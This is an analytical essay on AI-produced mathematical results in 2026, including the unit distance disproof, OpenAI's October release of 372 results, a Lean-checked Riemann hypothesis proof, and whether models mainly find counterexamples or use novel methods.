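In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, meaning that for any exponent above 1, such as 1.01, it eventually stays below n raised to that power. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a counterexample. According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, many mathematicians considered it the most significant AI result up to that point. That judgement is about the problem's importance and doesn't settle whether the method was new.

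Experts have said more about two of the ten results OpenAI announced in August. One was the first construction of a non-sofic group. Roughly, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table almost without error. Gowers called the question of whether non-sofic groups exist one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory. But he doubted that many experts had strongly believed every group was sofic, and he noted that the literature already contained several proposals for building one that wasn't. The model therefore had published ideas to try, though Gowers did not say whether it followed any.

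The other result concerns colouring the lines between every pair of points so that no triangle has all three sides the same colour. Two colours are enough for five points, with the sides of a pentagon red and its diagonals blue. Nesting this pattern inside itself works for 625 points with eight colours, and in general for 5^(k/2) points with k colours when k is even. OpenAI's model showed that the largest possible number of points for k colours grows faster than cᵏ for any fixed number c. Gowers had not necessarily expected to see this solved in his lifetime. He had once worked on an equivalent form of the problem, in what turned out to be the right direction.

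In October, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted two standard assumptions about how fast computers can solve certain problems. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. Computer scientists had assumed that the number of steps must grow essentially as n², but the new method lowers the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. For a list of a million numbers, that saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring the method's overhead. The result matters because researchers had used the assumption to argue that many other problems are hard.

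An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers understood it well enough to simplify and strengthen it. Nobody can yet say the same of several later results. The researchers' improvements do not show whether the proof's main idea was new.

### The October release

On 6 October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems, after consulting an advisory group that includes Gowers. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), OpenAI said that a single AI agent produced almost every result from a single prompt. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. Within four days, OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and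 colleagues consider repairs normal in research mathematics.

The release shows most clearly how varied the models' methods are. One result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The zeros still in question lie in a vertical strip of width 1, and the Riemann hypothesis is that they all lie on its centre line. OpenAI's model proved that none lies within 1/8 of either edge. Earlier proofs had ruled out zeros only in a thin part of the strip that narrows to nothing.

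Leech and colleagues cite a comment that there is "nothing much" original in the proof. The proof does introduce a new sieve (a way of counting numbers by filtering others out), but the paper presents its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible. Leech and colleagues also quote the number theorist Frank Calegari, who said that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis. Combining known methods can therefore prove a theorem that specialists thought was out of reach. This result also took more than one prompt, since OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure.

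The mathematician Roman Sauer found his own method in OpenAI's released solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), he describes a trick he had used several times, which replaces a curved space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave in the long run. The solutions use this trick and two papers based on it. Sauer still called the solutions "deeply creative" and said he was stunned. They depend on published ideas as clearly as First Proof's translated Möbius proof did, but the models had to connect the trick to problems very different from Sauer's.

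In another case, the model succeeded by dropping the usual plan. It proved that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether the equation has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. To extend the result to fractions, they wanted a suitable formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. Leech and colleagues explain that the model's proof does not need such a formula, though it relies on two other new results from the same release.

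The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is the strongest candidate for a new method. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. It states that puzzles in which almost all the rules can hold at once are extremely hard to distinguish from those in which almost none can. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years.

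Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code". A code here is a redundant way of writing a value, so that a few random checks will probably reveal an error. The new one is neither of the codes she would have expected, and she called its recursive construction "alien craziness". She also found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. It cites earlier work without explaining how that work can apply when there are theorems that seem to rule it out. The construction may well be original, but the paper explains even less about where it came from than the human papers that Gowers criticises.

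Later in October, OpenAI announced three more results. One was a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions, according to *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026). The conjecture is that a set containing a line segment in every direction has the same dimension as the space around it.

### The Riemann hypothesis and the December results

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge published only the Lean code. The day after the release, the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis.

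Torres also reports that, according to the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. The proof therefore depends heavily on published work, as any human proof of this size would. Torres adds that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results took a single prompt. Alpöge may have made some of the judgements about which directions to pursue.

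In *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, compared Alpöge to someone who finds a book in a library of every possible book and takes it off the shelf. He later agreed with a reader that this made Alpöge sound too passive, and said he did not know how to judge the achievement. Until people understand the proof, nobody can say whether it contains an idea as new as the one behind the cap-set solution or consists of a very large number of familiar steps.

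The invariant subspace problem should be easier to assess, because its solution takes only five pages. An operator is a rule that transforms the vectors in a space. The question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that on 2 December Anthropic posted a counterexample found by an internal model. Decades earlier, Per Enflo and Charles Read had built operators with no such subspace on other kinds of infinite-dimensional space. Specialists can now compare the counterexample with Enflo's and Read's constructions to see how much it draws on them.

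On the same day, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. Among the numbers a + b√−5, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these factors breaks down further. A class group measures how badly unique factorisation fails, and the conjecture predicts how often each class group occurs. Radar Digital (2026), in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture*, reports that a team of AI agents did the work under the guidance of mathematician Carlo Pagano. As with the Riemann proof, the division of labour makes it hard to say who supplied the main ideas.

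### Are models mainly good at counterexamples?

In August, Gowers observed that models had solved almost all of their most famous problems by finding an example or counterexample. He had in mind the unit distance conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture, the non-sofic group and the colouring result. Models had also proved difficult theorems, but most were not at the same level.

Gowers did not conclude that models have a special talent for counterexamples, partly because it is hard to say what counts as one. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Logically, this is a claim that some number N exists beyond which the statement always holds, but nobody would call N an example. Gowers preferred to call the non-sofic group an example, because he thought a counterexample should refute something that people had good reason to believe. The 3SUM result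 is also hard to classify, since it refutes an assumption by presenting an algorithm.

In December, djbinder tested the idea on a much larger set of results in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026). He ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any single year was four. According to a passage quoted in *Mathematical Proofs by AI* (2026), 95 of the top 300 were resolved in 2026, 88 of them by AI systems or people working with them and seven by people working alone.

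Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. djbinder therefore found no support for the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The share is similar in the October release, where Leech and colleagues classify 78 of the 372 results (21%) as counterexamples.

Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between Gowers's observation and this count. If each famous result had a one in five chance of being a counterexample, four in a row would happen about once in 625 times. Part of the difference arises because Gowers counted examples together with counterexamples, and he would not have called two of his four cases counterexamples in the strict sense.

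Timing probably matters more. Gowers wrote eight weeks before the October release and more than three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The Unique Games Conjecture, the Kakeya conjecture and the Riemann hypothesis are all theorems, and they are at least as prominent as the earlier counterexamples. His observation was fair in early August but no longer held by December.

The random sample seems to show the opposite, because 56% of the proposed solutions in OpenConjecture were counterexamples. The age of the problems can explain this. If a well-known conjecture has a simple counterexample, somebody will usually find it within a few years, so the conjectures that remain famous are those without one. A conjecture from a recent paper may never have been checked for one, and it may be false only because a condition was accidentally left out. The share of counterexamples fell in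 the third round, when the easy ones had gone, although the numbers in that round were small.

Gowers's explanation is that models do well by trying many ideas until one works. This holds up better than the observation that prompted it, because such a search can produce theorems as well as counterexamples. A low share of counterexamples therefore shows little about how well models choose which ideas to pursue.

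### The failures that nobody published

Successes alone cannot show how a model searches, because a system with good judgement and one that tries everything may produce the same proofs. The number of failed attempts would help distinguish the two systems, but companies have disclosed little about it.

OpenAI described its ten August results as "a selection", according to The Algorithmic Bridge, and put the total cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. In *OpenAI, updated* (2026), Calegari repeated a rumour that the company had tried about 500 problems, and thought it plausible. Understanding AI similarly guessed that the model had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If the rumour is right and a failure cost as much as a success, all the attempts together would have cost about $100,000, or $10,000 per solution.

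Leech and colleagues report that in the October release, the model solved 372 of about 4,000 problems, or roughly 9%. The rate was about 6% when counting only the problems that OpenAI classed as fully solved. OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten results. The day after the release, Marcus (2026) objected in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that outsiders knew neither the procedure nor the failure rate. The mathematician Henry Wilton also criticised OpenAI, in the reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, for not explaining how it had chosen the problems.

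This selection could produce the pattern Gowers reported, in which experts are amazed at first and then decide that the approach was not very novel. Suppose a model tries a standard set of techniques on 4,000 problems and solves the 9% where one of them happens to work. Every published proof will then look fairly familiar to a specialist who has studied it, and the model may never have identified which problems were promising.

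A failure rate above 90% is not evidence of poor ability. Human mathematicians don't report their failures either, and they had solved none of these problems before AI systems did. djbinder's count partly avoids the problem of unreported failures because it starts from a fixed ranking that includes every unsolved problem. A list of the roughly 3,600 problems its model did not solve would be the most useful thing OpenAI could release for studying method. If Gowers is right about pruning, a disproportionate share of those problems should require long chains of choices with little early sign of success.

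### The plateau that did not happen

The 2026 results contradict the plateau that Gowers predicted in September 2025. By May he had already raised his own assessment, comparing a model's work to a chapter of a PhD, and the results from August to November went far beyond that level.

The prediction fails even with his exception for relatively easy arguments that experts had missed. The top problems in djbinder's ranking are those that mathematicians had mentioned in many papers, and many specialists had worked on them. The exception cannot plausibly cover a proof of more than 250,000 pages. It might cover a result such as the five-page counterexample for invariant subspaces, although a short proof can be very hard to find.

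Gowers later argued, in August, that models could not yet be better than all humans at every aspect of mathematics because, given their speed, they would then have produced much more of a flood of results. Eight weeks later, the October release made this argument outdated too. It does not prove that models are better at everything, but the absence of a flood can no longer be used as evidence that they are not.

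Gowers's failed prediction of a plateau rested on two claims: that published proofs teach models to guess and check, and that guess and check would not get them far. The second claim was clearly wrong, at least for systems with this much knowledge and computing power, but the first may still be partly right. Sauer's trick and the zeta function result are consistent with a model applying or combining published techniques on a scale no person could match. The Unique Games proof fits that description less well.

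### Has any proof been as surprising as the cap-set solution?

Gowers set the cap-set solution as the standard for models. He asked for surprising methods, and added that the best such methods come to seem beautiful and natural with hindsight and should be hard to find by accident.

The Unique Games proof comes closest. It settles the whole conjecture, and its central construction astonished Moshkovitz, a specialist who had spent years on the problem. But the surprise was Moshkovitz's rather than Gowers's, and Moshkovitz also found the construction bizarre and thought that a proof using a more natural code might exist. By contrast, the polynomial argument for cap sets was short enough for mathematicians to absorb and reuse almost at once.

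The zeta function result shows the clearest early sign of usefulness, since four other papers in the same release cite it and at least one later paper builds on it, but its method seems less surprising than its conclusion. In the counterexample for invariant subspaces, the method may turn out to be the more surprising part. The counterexample is short enough to study closely, but it was only three days old on 5 December. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis surpasses every earlier bound on the zeros, but its method has to be understood before anyone can call it natural or apply it elsewhere.

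So no result had clearly met Gowers's standard by early December. This is weak evidence that models cannot meet it, because human mathematicians rarely do either and most of the candidates were less than three months old. Meeting the standard also depends on people having time to understand each proof, and models were producing proofs much faster than specialists could read them.
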